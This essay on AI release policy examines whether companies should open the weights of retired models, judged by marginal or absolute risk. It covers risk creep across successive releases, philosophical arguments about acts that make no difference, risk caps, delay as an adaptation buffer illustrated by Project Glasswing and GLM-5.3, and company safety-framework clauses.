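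For biology and hacking, the evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk. Wallace and colleagues also warned developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach the High threshold even if no single release made a clear jump.

The study can't show which test OpenAI would follow if the two conflicted, because the model was below the High threshold and close to existing open models, so both tests permitted its release. We would need to see what OpenAI did with a model that had reached High when an equally capable open model was already available.

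### The best case for each baseline

With a fixed baseline, a company's limit stays the same even if another developer publishes something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's main worry about fixed baselines is that they could hold a company back while its competitors press ahead. This worry applies much less to a retired model, because keeping old weights private doesn't delay the company's next product or take anything away from its customers. A company with a new open model to sell could more reasonably say that a fixed baseline puts it at a disadvantage.

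If the company instead wants to know the effect of publishing this model tomorrow, it should compare the model with the best open model. In the invented example, a fixed baseline would attribute 42 points of danger to the release, although misusers already have 40 of them. The best open model is also the only moving baseline that won't fall after the company has acted on it, because nobody can recall an open model. Williams and colleagues add that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. This is true in that testers can run the same tests on two models but can't observe how many attacks a model will cause. The advantage depends on the company testing both models equally hard and choosing an existing model that misusers would really use instead.

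The safeguarded closed API is the right baseline when people would otherwise use it. That may be true of misusers in a field where no open model performs well and the closed models' safeguards are weak. It is probably also true of many people who would leave a newer chatbot for a reopened GPT-4o, so for the harms alleged in the lawsuits, this baseline counts against release.

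## How small permitted increases add up, and who is responsible for them

The best open model is the right baseline for predicting what one release will do. But a company that uses this baseline for one release after another can allow a large rise in risk through a series of small increases.

Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that raises the yearly chance of some disaster by no more than 0.05 percentage points. Over a year, developers want to publish twelve models that each add 0.02 points. All twelve pass, and together they add:

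12 × 0.02 = 0.24 points

If the yearly chance was 0.10% before the first release, it is 0.34% after the last.

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Write R₀ for the risk before any of the releases, R₁ for the risk after the first, and so on. When we add up the increases, the middle terms cancel:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₂ − R₁₁) = R₁₂ − R₀

The rule limits each increase in risk but not the total increase. Better defences may reduce the risk in the meantime, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check whether they have.

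These small increases in risk can mean many deaths. If the disaster is a pandemic that kills 30 million people, Greenblatt's estimate for Covid-19, an extra 0.02 percentage points of annual risk means 6,000 more expected deaths a year, and an extra 0.24 points means 72,000.

### Splitting one large step into small ones

Five releases that each added 0.048 points would all pass this rule, even though together they would increase the danger as much as a single release that added 0.24 points, which would fail by a wide margin.

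A company can unintentionally split a step this way by opening its retired models oldest first. On the same invented scale from 0 to 100, the best open model scores 60. The company has five retired flagships, and its rule allows it to release a model that scores up to 5 points above the best open model.

| Retired model | Best open model before release | Retired model's score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
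| Oldest | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Second | 64 | 68 | 4 |
| Third | 68 | 72 | 4 |
| Fourth | 72 | 76 | 4 |
| Newest | 76 | 80 | 4 |

All five releases pass. If the company had asked about the newest model first, the answer would have been no, because 80 is 20 points above 60. If the absolute hazard threshold H is 70, the third release crosses it, although its increase looks the same as the others.

Testers may not notice steps of this size, since an error of 3 points on each score can hide a 4-point difference. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* asks developers to identify at least the "substantial" increases in marginal risk, and defines substantial as greater than detectable, so a long series of undetectable increases would pass without being identified.

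Testing errors don't cancel out over time. If a company publishes a model that is more capable than its tests suggested, the baseline rises permanently, and wrongly holding back another model doesn't lower it.

The retired models to worry about are the ones slightly ahead of existing open models, which a rule against large increases lets through.

### Who has warned about this, and whether it has happened

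The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases of open models can add up to a substantial increase in total risk even if the marginal risk of each one appears acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum called this problem "risk creep" in 2025, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same point about baselines that include recent AI models.

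Williams and colleagues at GovAI describe two ways that comparing a model with competitors' models could erode safety standards. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, each company's decision is defensible, but nobody tracks the total increase in risk. In a "race to the bottom", a single careless developer lowers the standard for everyone.

The relative test can also allow much more capable models to be opened overnight. Suppose a careless developer publishes a model that scores 80 while the best open model is at 60. Every company that follows the test may then immediately open all its retired models that score 80 or less. A rule that forbids any increase in the highest open score would stop a gradual rise but not these releases, because they don't raise that score any further.

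Drug companies compete hard to reach the market, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators, who demand extensive testing before a drug goes on sale, and to the rejection, lawsuits and damage to their reputation that companies face if they cut corners. It finds liability for AI harms underdeveloped by comparison, and customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. Regulators also cannot order published weights off the market as they can a drug.

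There seems to be no documented case of a series of releases, each approved because it added little risk, together raising the risk of a disaster to an unacceptable level. Williams and colleagues call their two dynamics possible and plausible but give no example of either.

There is evidence that the baseline moves. On Epoch AI's general index, the scores of leading open models rose by 15 points between December 2024 and February 2026, in steps of no more than 7. But a general index doesn't measure danger, and there is no sign that the developers approved these models under a limit on marginal risk. The gpt-oss release is closer to the pattern of small permitted increases, because rival open models came out during OpenAI's tests and helped to justify publication, but it was only one small step.

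Rules have also loosened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance after a new version of the company's framework allowed it to justify deployment by comparison with competitors. Looser rules make risk creep easier, but they don't show that risk has increased.

The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance. Adding 0.24 percentage points to the annual risk means about one additional disaster every 400 years, so nobody could detect the increase by counting disasters.

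### The case against marginal risk as a concept

The AI researcher David Krueger goes further than these critics. In a blog post, he dismissed the whole idea of marginal risk as BS and an excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems. The post is mainly about developing frontier models, but most of its objections also apply to publishing older models.

Krueger compares an AI company to a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding out that another laboratory is equally careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. That is true, but the second laboratory would also fail the relative test, because it adds almost a full percentage point to the monthly chance of a pandemic if the two risks are independent. The relative test faces a harder case when the second actor adds nothing to the risk, for example because a terrorist already has an equally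 good open model.

Krueger's practical objections are stronger. A company can stay within any limit on the size of a step by taking smaller steps more often, and Krueger had not seen anyone propose a limit on the rate. Increases also add up across developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, although each can say that it added only 1%. Krueger also thinks that judging systems only by the risk they add works against cooperation, because developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and this norm leaves everybody with those risks.

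Krueger also argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's share of the total risk should be at least a tenth. If together they had a 20% chance of causing human extinction, a tenth of that would still be 2%, which few people would accept.

A reader replied that the shares can be very unequal. In their example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first system built determines the outcome. The reader calculated the totals for two and three developers, and the same method gives the total for one.

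| Number of developers | Chance that somebody builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Most of the added risk comes from the first developer, and the third adds much less than a third of the total. Krueger accepted the correction and amended the post, but pointed out that simple division works better when the risks are small. With independent risks of 1% each, three developers add 1, 0.99 and 0.98 percentage points. Krueger also noted that extra developers might intensify competition and lead everyone to take more risks.

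The reader's point helps a company whose retired model has an open match. It also makes the first release above H far more serious than any that follow, and risk creep makes that release easy to miss. In the table of five retired models, the third release was the first to cross H, but a company looking only at marginal risk would have seen another 4-point increase.

Another commenter objected that AI companies don't justify their work this way. The commenter said they think their participation improves the odds of a good future, which is a claim about benefits. Krueger answered that the criticism was of how institutions use the concept, whatever individuals believe.

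### Can an act be wrong if it makes no difference?

The argument for publishing a model because its capabilities are already available depends on the moral premise that a company may do so if it adds almost no harm and has real benefits. Philosophers have debated similar premises for decades.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in Polish in the journal *Etyka* in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) opens with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would be better off without this research but says, correctly, that someone else will otherwise do it. Glover observes that a hired killer could give the same excuse. Most of us don't take the excuse seriously, but it is hard to refute if you judge acts by their consequences.

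Glover distinguishes the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. The first claim often seems true only because the act is compared with a much larger problem. Saving one person seems trivial next to world hunger, though we don't consider a life trivial in other contexts. Similarly, an increase of 0.02 percentage points looks negligible next to all the risks from AI, but it amounts to 6,000 expected deaths a year.

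Sometimes each act really does have only a tiny effect on each person. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one person's plate. A week later they come back with moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean. The bandits leave believing they have done no harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.

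Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, we should hold each person responsible for a fraction of the total instead of none of it. In his example, each bandit has taken a hundred beans, which is one lunch. By the same principle, each of the twelve developers at the start of this section is responsible for a twelfth of the 0.24 points, even if no test could have detected its contribution.

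*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a similar case in which a thousand torturers each add imperceptibly to the pain of a thousand victims, who end up in agony. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) connects such puzzles to the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, which killed people and had allegedly imperceptible but slightly harmful effects on many others.

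Glover treats harms with a sharp threshold differently. In an election, a vote for a candidate who would win or lose anyway doesn't affect the outcome. Some dangerous abilities may work like this, if an attack is impossible until a model reaches a certain score. But a company seldom knows what that score is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 20 points, a 4-point increase has a 20% chance of crossing it, so the company can't treat the increase as harmless just because most such increases turn out to be.

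### When several acts would each have been enough

The hardest cases for this approach are those in which several people act and any one of their acts would have been enough to cause the harm. Parfit imagines two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither man makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit appealed to the effects of what the two men do together.

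Parfit later withdrew that appeal. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) argues that each person can act rightly, given what the other does, while the two together act wrongly. "Rightly" here means right in light of all the facts, and has nothing to do with blame. Parfit says that in practice people should do what has the best expected results on the evidence they have, so a gunman who can't be sure that the other will hit has no excuse.

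Open releases usually come one after another, so only the first makes the difference. But when several companies are about to release models at once, as in the summer of 2025, each can say that the others will do so anyway. If the models were above H, each company might be right that its own decision changed nothing, even though together they could have kept the ability private.

Companies also have to decide without knowing whether an equal model is really available to misusers. Parfit's example of trapped miners fits this situation. Ten men are in one of two flooding shafts, and the chances are equal. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. The expected numbers saved are:

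first or second gate: 0.5 × 10 = 5

third gate: 9

We should close the third gate, even though another choice would certainly be better if we knew all the facts. Keeping a retired model closed while giving researchers access to it can be a similar choice, in which the company accepts a small, certain loss to avoid a chance of a large one. The strength of the case depends on the size of each loss and the probability of the large one. For a model that is plainly weaker than many open ones, that probability may be too small to matter.

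Glover thinks the most promising reply to the weapons scientist is that refusing has side effects. A scientist who refuses on principle may slightly change how colleagues see such work, and is freer to campaign against it. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each sale makes the next more likely. A famous developer's release could likewise make other releases more likely, even if the model itself adds nothing, because others can cite it, as one GPT-4o petition cites xAI's Grok releases.

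According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching summary of the paper, Glover still accepts that an act isn't wrong if it truly changes nothing. But Glover worries that if people generally believed this, they would use bad versions of the argument to excuse terrible behaviour. Glover's solution, as the summary describes it, is to keep the idea to a small number of people. That won't work for AI companies, because they publish their safety policies where less careful competitors can read them.

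I think the moral premise holds only in a narrow form. A company does little wrong by publishing a model that adds no risk, provided it has good evidence of that and has considered the example it sets. The premise doesn't cover a model that adds a small risk, because a small increase in catastrophic risk can amount to a great deal of harm.

### Liability when no single company made the difference

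Courts sometimes hold people responsible for harm that would have happened without them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could say that its precautions would have changed nothing, because the other four mines would still have caused the disease. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every company liable anyway, setting aside the usual "but-for" test, under which a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have occurred without its conduct.

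The closest parallel in AI is one person harmed through several models, such as someone whose harasser uses more than one to make sexual images of them. The parallel is weaker when someone misusing AI relied on one model but could have used another, because the company's defence would then be that a substitute existed, not that other companies had also contributed to the harm.

Williams and colleagues see particular legal danger for a company that recognises a risk, protects against it, and later weakens the protection because a competitor did. Such a company would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Releasing the weights of many retired flagship models would put their developers in this position. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Opus 4 and somebody used them to obtain a weapon, its own announcement of precautionary safeguards would be evidence against it. Williams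 and colleagues do not give a full legal analysis, so their work shows a risk of liability but not how a court would rule.

### Limiting the total

The direct remedy for risk creep is a cap on total risk. A developer may publish m only if:

R(A with m) ≤ C

where A is everything already available and C is the highest total that society will accept. If the yearly chance of disaster starts at 0.10% and C is 0.30%, ten of the twelve models pass and the last two fail. Splitting a release into smaller steps no longer helps.

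Other industries set numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Total risk still grows as airlines fly more and utilities build more plants, but no plant is allowed a higher risk because a nearby plant is dangerous.

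Nobody can yet estimate the total risk from open models nearly this precisely, and the same paper lists accumulation across the industry as an unsolved problem. A cap also has to be divided among developers. If it is first come, first served, one careless release can use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for careful ones. Once the total is above C, the formula rules out even a model that adds no risk, which brings back the hard case where a company gives up a release for almost no protection.

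A government could instead cap each company separately. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between three frontier companies in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. In its main scenario, the cap cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These figures are assumptions taken from another group's worked example, not a forecast, and they concern development rather than open weights. They still show the weakness of a cap per company. If the three risks were equal and independent, a 40% total would mean about 16% each. With six companies at the same limit, the total would be:

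1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 65%

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for the components of a single AI system, with continual estimates based on its behavior in use. This would be difficult to apply to open weights because developers can't observe most uses of a downloaded model.

A company could also keep the best open model as its usual baseline and periodically compare its models with a fixed one. An annual comparison with the tools of 2023 would reveal the whole 0.24 points. By then, however, people would have downloaded all twelve models, and the company could only stop publishing more. Using the fixed baseline before every release would solve that problem, but a fixed baseline with a fixed limit is an absolute threshold. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes categories of expected harm, with the response to each decided in advance. This stops a company from relaxing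 its standards as the baseline rises, as long as it can estimate the harm.

European transport regulation takes another approach, called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Applied here, the permitted increase would be zero, so a company could not open its retired models in 4-point steps.

The principle applies imperfectly to AI, because a railway that installs new signals usually removes the old ones, whereas a new open model adds to those already available. Two models that are each no worse than the existing ones can be more useful in combination, and more people may use them. The choice of comparison matters even more, because the state of the art in transport is normally something a regulator has accepted as safe. A company that compares its model with the most dangerous one anybody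 has published reverses the principle. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it drop safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as those prevailing across the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. Sharing would reduce mistakes about what competitors are doing. But the prevailing standard can fall, and a developer that ignores the commitment can still lower it for everyone else.

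## What a delay before release achieves

The best reason for a company to treat a model's age as grounds for release is that defenders can prepare while the model is still closed. If they do, releasing the model later can be safer than releasing it when it was new, even though its files have not changed.

### Where the time comes from

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which we know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still build defences. Toner doubts that governments can keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists indefinitely, because any fixed level of AI performance rapidly becomes cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. Toner thinks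 delaying the spread by months or years is more realistic, and considers the existing gap between closed frontier models and their open equivalents valuable.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model where the gap comes from. Let i be the money a developer spends on computing to train a model, and fₜ(i) the performance it buys at time t. Chips and algorithms improve, so:

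fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i)

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper over time, so developers can get more performance from the same budget. The biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones. By the time smaller developers reach the same abilities, the biggest spenders usually have better models, which they can use for defence.

The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget could train an equally capable model four years after the leader. A company that publishes the weights of a retired flagship before any open model matches it removes the rest of that wait, because it has already paid for the training.

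Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how quickly people use it. Suppose the frontier reaches a dangerous ability in month 0. Developers take d months to recognise the danger, defenders then take b months to put defences in place, and an open model with the same ability appears in month L. The defences are ready in time if:

d + b ≤ L

Toner suggests delaying open releases, which raises L, and forecasting dangerous abilities better, which lowers d. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, developers may discover some abilities only after a model is widely available.

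Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. If several new threats arrive within a few years, or the defences are very hard to build, b could exceed any delay we can realistically get. Toner also limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

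Delay should help most in cybersecurity, because defenders can use a model to find flaws before attackers have it. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on this basis in April 2026. It gave its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that such abilities would soon spread.

The partners found flaws quickly, verifying at least 129,000 between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported as early as May that progress was limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and no longer by finding them.

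Some organisations fixed flaws in their own software quickly. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 and patched 271 flaws. That was more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic has to report a flaw and wait for the project's maintainers to fix it. The table combines May figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, with two later counts from EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

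| Count published or reported in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Confirmed fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 217 | 4% |
| November 30 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The security firm VulnCheck says in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the project looks like "a staggering failure", because Anthropic listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. That comparison is too harsh, since nobody outside Anthropic had yet reviewed most of the findings. The number of fixes may also have been out of date, because Anthropic updates its public ledger in infrequent batches, which could explain part of the jump to 629 fixes. Even so, nearly nine in ten of the reported flaws had no confirmed fix in the latest count.

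More automation doesn't easily solve this. In October, Anthropic launched a service that scans open-source projects and sends its findings directly to maintainers who sign up. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to decide on the other nine. Somebody still has to check the reports, and The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

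Meanwhile, open models caught up. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's ledger showed only 202 fixes on September 8. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. It was weaker at longer operations. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. By early November, seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement, anyone could also download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at simulated attacks as Anthropic's later Mythos 5.

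An unfinished defence may give little protection against a capable attacker. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, an attacker with an open model can find all of them, and any one is enough for an attack. If defenders have an independent chance of fixing each flaw, the chance that they fix all ten is:

50% chance for each flaw: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

90% chance: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

99% chance: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

In this example, most of the protection comes from the last few fixes. Real attackers don't find every flaw and must get past other defences, so early fixes help more than the example suggests.

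Anthropic's disclosure rules show that the time available for each fix is shrinking. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will usually wait 30 days before disclosing a serious flaw, down from 90. It explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. But it makes exceptions for flaws that people can't fix that fast, such as those in critical infrastructure or technical standards. Defenders may therefore need the longest delay for infrastructure, where an attack could do the most damage.

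The head start may also have mattered less than Anthropic suggests. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws without waiting for an open equivalent. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. That is reassuring about the published flaws, but most of Anthropic's findings were still private.

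### Why biology needs longer

A better model helps defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. Once researchers have a promising treatment, they still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients.

Toner, who claims no expertise in biosecurity, suggests several defences that don't rely on AI. Governments could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment, and expand systems for detecting outbreaks. Protective equipment is probably the quickest to obtain, if factories have spare capacity. The vaccines need research, and no government can guarantee when it will be finished.

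DNA screening acts earliest, because it can stop a misuser from getting the material. A company that makes DNA to order checks whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. It is hard to get every supplier to do this, and a misuser needs only one that doesn't.

The American attempt shows how long even a partial rule can take. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for screening standards, and the White House published a framework in April 2024. Buyers with federal research funding were due to start following it in late April 2025, 18 months after the order, but it did not cover people who bought DNA with private money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

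Even without that interruption, 18 months is more than twice the lag of open models in cybersecurity, and their lag in biology may be even shorter. In the formula, b alone would therefore exceed L.

Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. A company whose old model is above the hazard threshold H in biology should not assume that waiting a few months has made the model safe. The company can keep it closed for longer, but that preserves the buffer only if no other developer opens an equivalent model.

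### How an old model's danger changes

Both sides of the absolute test can change after a model's release. Its worst-case ability D rises as people find better ways to use it, and the threshold H rises as new defences allow society to tolerate more ability.

The clearest recent measurement of a change in D comes from the Lyptus Research study, in which a token budget five times as large raised the length of hacking task that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, an equal improvement in frontier models would take:

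log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

The larger budget therefore produced a bigger gain than the six to seven months of progress by which open models lag in cybersecurity. Anyone who could pay could get this gain when the model came out, but more people will be able to afford it as computing gets cheaper.

Better software and further training can have similar effects. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools and improving its prompts, and found that most improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But the gains vary by field, and OpenAI's attempt to retrain gpt-oss for hacking barely improved it.

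Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of running a model only slowly. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. One rough guess is that a model of Mythos Preview's size costs $10,000 a day to run. If so, cheaper hardware alone would still leave the cost at $5,000 a day after two years. Dangerous abilities usually become cheap sooner because developers build smaller models that have them, but those models don't make the old one any cheaper to run.

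Defences, by contrast, lower the hazard. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability that has spread to a given extent. The same ability can therefore be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable in another, as Tse and colleagues point out.

Publishing a patch for a software flaw can make some people less safe for a time, because it reveals the flaw to attackers but protects only the people who have installed it. GLM-5.3, for example, turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received them.

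Publication is permanent, so a model has to stay below the threshold after its release. If s is the number of months since publication, the absolute test becomes:

D(s) < H(s) for every s from 0 onwards

Suppose that on an invented scale a model scores 60 when the threshold is 65. Better tools add one point a month to the model's ability, and defences add half a point to the threshold. The model passes on release day, but it reaches the threshold after ten months:

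(65 − 60) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10

The gains from better tools will eventually slow, because the weights limit what a model can do. A company can allow for these gains by publishing a model only if it is below the threshold by some margin.

### Three developers that used the interval for safety work

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It announced the model in February but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and its partners studied possible misuse and built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's writing. OpenAI considered this too inaccurate to use on its own, so the defence was unfinished when the weights came out. Two researchers from Brown University had already published a replica of the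 full model in August. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, and GPT-2 was too weak for the unfinished defence to matter much.

Z.AI had more reason for caution with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, and at first gave access only to trusted partners. At the same time, it launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan software for flaws (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)). According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company's tests found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Z.AI later widened access through an API and then released the weights.

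A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI is not a disinterested judge, since it later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI. Still, releasing in stages was an improvement on publishing everything at once.

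However, Z.AI held back the weights for only about two weeks. Even under Anthropic's shortened disclosure policy, a maintainer who heard about a serious flaw on the day of the announcement would still have had 16 days left to fix it when the weights came out. The safeguards Z.AI strengthened in that time also proved weak when Fasano and colleagues tested them. Two weeks was enough to find flaws and brief partners, but probably not to get most fixes installed.

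Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored 33%. The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement:

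(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

Casper and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Filtering training data has substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but researchers don't know how well it works when harmful and useful abilities are intertwined, as in hacking and cyberdefence. Filtering can also fail in biology, as Casper and colleagues note it did for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it later.

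### Waiting for a date or for a finished defence

A delay makes a dangerous model safer to publish only if defenders finish the relevant work before the weights are public. Starting a programme to find flaws, or passing a law that suppliers don't yet have to follow, does not protect anyone from a model that people can already download.

Suppose one company opens every model after 12 months, and another waits until defences against each model's dangerous abilities are in place. The times in the table are invented.

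| Type of danger | Defences ready after | Opening after 12 months | Opening when defences are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser that updates itself | 2 months | Waits 10 months longer than necessary | Opens after 2 months |
| Flaws in hospital equipment | 30 months | Opens 18 months too early | Opens after 30 months |
| A weapon with no workable defence | Never | Opens anyway | Stays closed |

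Most powerful models have several dangerous abilities, so the second company would have to wait for the slowest defence. In this example, a model that could attack both browsers and hospital equipment would stay closed for 30 months. The company would not have to wait for new defences before opening a model that is below H in every field.

Under the calendar rule, anyone can check the date, and defenders know how long they have. A company that instead waits for defences could keep raising its requirements to protect its business, or declare the defences ready too soon. To prevent both, it could publish measurable conditions in advance, such as the share of affected hospitals that must install a patch or the share of DNA suppliers that must screen orders. An outside body could then check whether the conditions have been met. A date would still be useful as a minimum wait or as a deadline for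 reviewing progress.

Often nobody will be able to say that a defence is finished, because new flaws appear as developers write new software, and governments can let screening programmes lapse. The condition should therefore require a stated level of protection that somebody has the money and duty to maintain. That level should include a margin, since people may find better ways to use the model.

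Waiting longer also harms defenders, but vetted access can reduce that harm. Anthropic offers approved security teams versions of its models with fewer safeguards. The Hacker News describes tests in which Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 hacking tasks at the access level for authorised attack testing, the same number as with no safeguards. At the level for purely defensive work, the safeguards blocked 46 of the 50, so some defenders would still gain from an open model.

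A more serious weakness of the rule based on finished defences is that one developer can't enforce it on the others. If another company publishes an equally dangerous model first, the buffer ends. The defences are still worth finishing, because people need them against the model already released.

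## Which test company policies and laws use

Several large AI companies have decided in advance what their own rules will require if a rival publishes a model equal to a dangerous one they keep closed. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them compared their own models' risk with that of competitors' models.

Most of these clauses let a company weaken the filters on a closed model or guard its weights less strictly against theft. The company can quickly reverse either decision. Publishing the weights is a separate and permanent decision, and a clause that permits weaker filters doesn't automatically permit publication.

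### What seven developers allow

| Developer and policy | Baseline | What a rival's release permits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI models of 2023 for novel weapons; other developers' models when judging Anthropic's share of the risk | Going ahead even though the industry's total risk is high | Report how competitors compare, the benefits, and efforts to get regulation; board and trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role |
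| OpenAI, April 2025 (revision announced August 2026) | Tools of 2021 for known biological threats; rivals' deployed models when judging safeguards | Weaker safeguards in the field concerned | Confirm the rival's release; no meaningful rise in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other publicly available models | Weaker security for the weights | The model's abilities must not differ meaningfully from those of available models with weaker security |
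| Meta, 2025 (now superseded) | The world without this particular model | Treating the model as below the critical threshold | The catastrophe must be possible without the model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Other tools and information, including open-weight models | Concluding that the model adds little | None reported |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, possibly including models | Concluding that the model adds little | None reported |
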